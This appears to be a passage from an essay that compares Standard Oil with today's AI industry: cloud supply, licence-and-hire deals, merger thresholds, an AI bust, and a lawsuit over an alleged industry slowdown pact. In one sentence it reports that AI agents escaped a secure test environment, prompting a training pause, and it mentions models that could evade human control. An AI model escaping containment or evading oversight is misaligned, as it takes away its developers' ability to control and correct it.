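OpenAI was more dependent at first, because Microsoft was its only cloud supplier. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Hit with Antitrust Lawsuit Over AI Pricing and OpenAI Deal* (2025) reports that ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, claiming it had used this arrangement to limit OpenAI's computing power and raise prices. If they are right, Microsoft held back its own customer, much as Standard used its pipelines to hold back independent refiners.

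Microsoft replied that any harm to subscribers was indirect and speculative (Amy Miller, 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The judge threw out the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). The arrangement had ended in January 2025, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, and that November OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon.

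Google's chips are the nearest equivalent to Standard's pipelines, because Google uses them and sells access to competitors. Suppose a unit of computing costs Google $40 to provide and it charges Anthropic $60. If Anthropic would buy every unit Google can spare, each unit Gemini uses costs Google $60 in lost sales, so Gemini's computing is effectively no cheaper than Anthropic's. Google would have a more serious advantage if it refused to sell, as Standard in effect did with its pipelines. At present, favoured supply mostly helps the large developers as a group against smaller ones.

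### Hiring a competitor's staff instead of buying the company

Standard bought 123 refineries and dismantled at least 75. The largest technology companies have often paid to license an AI start-up's technology and hired its leaders instead of buying the company.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, in a deal reportedly worth about $650 million. Inflection survived but stopped trying to build leading models. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models, and hired its founder and other senior people. The price was reportedly about $20 billion. This deal was closer to Standard Oil's purchases because Groq's chips competed with Nvidia's.

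Such a deal can remove a competitor almost as completely as scrapping a refinery, since a developer that loses its researchers can't easily train another model. But the researchers can later leave and compete with the buyer. David Reighard sold one Pittsburgh refinery to Standard and built another a year later. AI researchers in California have even more freedom to do this, because state law voids most agreements not to compete. High prices also encourage people to found start-ups in the hope of selling them, just as Standard's generous offers encouraged people to build refineries.

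Buyouts did much less to build the leading AI companies than they did to build Standard. None of these deals combined two leading developers, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue by selling more.

### What merger law would stop

Standard made its most important purchases before the United States had a federal competition law. The Clayton Act of 1914 banned purchases of a competitor's shares that would substantially reduce competition, and in 1950 Congress extended the ban to purchases of plants and other assets. Since 1976 companies have had to report most large purchases to the government in advance and wait while officials review them.

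Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. Combining two firms with shares of a% and b% adds 2ab points, because

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab

Du estimates that in early 2026 OpenAI had 34% of sales of access to language models and DeepSeek had 13%. A merger between them would easily meet the test, because it would add 884 points to an index of market concentration that already stood at 2,086.

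The presumption is much weaker against a series of small purchases. Suppose Standard starts with 10% of refining and buys competitors that each have 1%. The first purchase adds only 20 points, and no single purchase adds more than 100 until Standard has over half the market. The agencies can challenge a smaller purchase on other evidence or treat the whole series as one strategy, but they have to notice the pattern in time.

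Licence-and-hire deals are harder for regulators to catch, because a company that hires people and buys a non-exclusive licence may not have to report the deal. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal of this kind with Inflection counted as a merger, but approved it.

### Could an AI bust do what the refining slump did?

Tom Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. According to PYMNTS, Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had already argued that a few firms that controlled data, computing and distribution were coming to dominate AI.

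Railroad construction collapsed after a financial crash in September 1873. At its peak in the early 1870s, it had cost $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the American economy, the historian Liaquat Ahamed notes in Fortune (2026). The crash could have helped Standard and its allies take over refineries in Pittsburgh and elsewhere from 1874, but it can't explain why Standard was able to buy most of its Cleveland competitors in 1872.

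The slump in refining had started earlier and better fits Wheeler's main point that a glut can lead competitors to sell their firms. By 1872, overcapacity had already given many owners a reason to sell.

In Cleveland, however, the threat of ruinous freight rates also pushed owners to sell. If AI followed the same pattern, the companies best placed to buy would be those that control something their competitors need, such as cloud computing. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* similarly argues that the benefits of earlier infrastructure booms spread widely, but that this time the cloud companies may be able to keep them, either through continued profits or by consolidating the industry after a bust.

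AI had no glut of this kind in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic was paying extra for computing at short notice. One could still develop if companies finish the data centres they have ordered just as customers' spending slows. Anthropic would be especially exposed because it can't cancel most of its contracts.

The likely buyers might also be short of money. Investors used to be reassured that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon paid for much of the AI boom out of profits. Alhambra Partners thinks this may still be true of Microsoft and Alphabet but doubts it is true of Meta and Amazon. Fewer buyers would mean fewer takeovers, but those that did happen would leave more of the industry owned by the same companies.

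A bust could help newcomers too. If a data centre cost $10 billion and its creditors sold it for $4 billion, the new owner could charge much less for computing and still earn a good return. New developers could then train models more cheaply. The benefit would not last as long as that of a cheap railroad did, because AI chips become outdated within a few years. Open-weight models would also remain available if the companies that made them failed, as the Princeton article acknowledges.

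Merger law might be least effective in the general bust Wheeler worries about. A company can defend an otherwise illegal purchase by showing that the target is about to fail and that no available buyer would harm competition less. In a bust, many developers might qualify. Challenging the purchases in court afterwards would take years. The government sued Standard 36 years after the alleged conspiracy began, and the government's search case against Google, filed in 2020, is still on appeal. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets.

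Wheeler is therefore right that a slump would be dangerous, but the slump of the 1870s did not produce a monopoly by itself. Standard also had favoured freight and faced no merger law. Cloud companies could have an advantage similar to favoured freight, but freedom to merge now depends on how strictly the government treats rescues of failing companies.

### Did the leading AI companies agree to slow down?

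Rockefeller also tried to raise prices by getting refiners to limit their output. Four paying AI subscribers now accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of agreeing to limit how fast their models improve. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement.

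The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development and improving safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The complaint describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

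Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs use this sequence to argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

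The public statements alone are fairly weak evidence, because competitors can all say they favour a slower pace without promising one another anything. Lehane's confirmation is more useful to the plaintiffs because it shows direct contact, but the companies may have discussed safety tests without agreeing when to release their models. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI in the remarks Stan reports, so the case against that company seems weaker.

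The plaintiffs also have to show a loss. They say a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. To measure that loss, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have become without the slowdown.

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment the day after the filing. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the case was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, and the court had not certified a class, which would allow the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of all subscribers.

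### Why a slowdown could serve both safety and profit

Suppose four developers each have $10 billion a year left after paying to run their models, and each spends $9 billion of it on training. If they all cut training to $5 billion, none falls behind the others and each one's profit rises from $1 billion to $5 billion. Customers pay the same prices but get worse models than they would have under competition. The developers could therefore gain from a slowdown even if they didn't care about safety.

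Companies with sincere concerns might want the same agreement. A developer that fears its next model could evade human control may need several months to test it, but if it waits alone, it may lose customers to competitors that don't. OpenAI did pause training on its own in September 2026, for the second time, after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. A company that paused alone for longer would risk losing more customers. Much of the harm from a serious accident would also fall on people who aren't customers, so customers may not reward enough caution.

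The plaintiffs complain that competitors made the decision privately. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

American law gives the companies limited room to defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might treat a shared safety test differently from an agreement to delay new models, because with a test each developer could still release its model as soon as it passed.

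For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether the law should give such cooperation special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several wanted the government to issue guidance instead. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would challenge a proposed plan. One expert supported such letters but warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought the government should regulate AI directly. The Chamber is a business lobby and the experts were not a representative sample, but their answers differed enough to show they weren't simply repeating its position.

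The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, the companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do, but an agreement on the pace of development would still be risky.

An exemption looks unlikely in any case. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the companies' sincerity. Amodei's essay had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the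 request a "ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks.

The accusation that leading AI firms want a slowdown to shut out competitors is more plausible for a slowdown that binds everyone than for a private agreement among the leaders. A law that froze all developers at their present level would preserve the leaders' advantage, whereas if only the leaders slowed down for six months, a competitor six months behind could catch up.

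### Could an AI cartel last?

Hoffman (*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, 2026) doubts that AI companies could form a lasting cartel like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that coordinates production. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does not want to join one, and Hoffman thinks technology executives are too used to fighting each other.

Rockefeller's attempts to limit refining in the 1870s failed because participating refiners exceeded their quotas and outsiders expanded. An agreement among four American AI companies would also leave out competitors, including Meta and the Chinese developers, whose open-weight models customers can already use.

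AI companies could also cheat on an agreement more easily than refiners could. A railroad knew how many barrels a refiner shipped, but a developer can train a model in private for months before outsiders see it. To enforce a slowdown, the companies would have to let someone inspect their computing and research. If they inspected one another, they would learn commercial secrets that help a cartel work. An independent inspector could check a safety agreement without passing those secrets to competitors.
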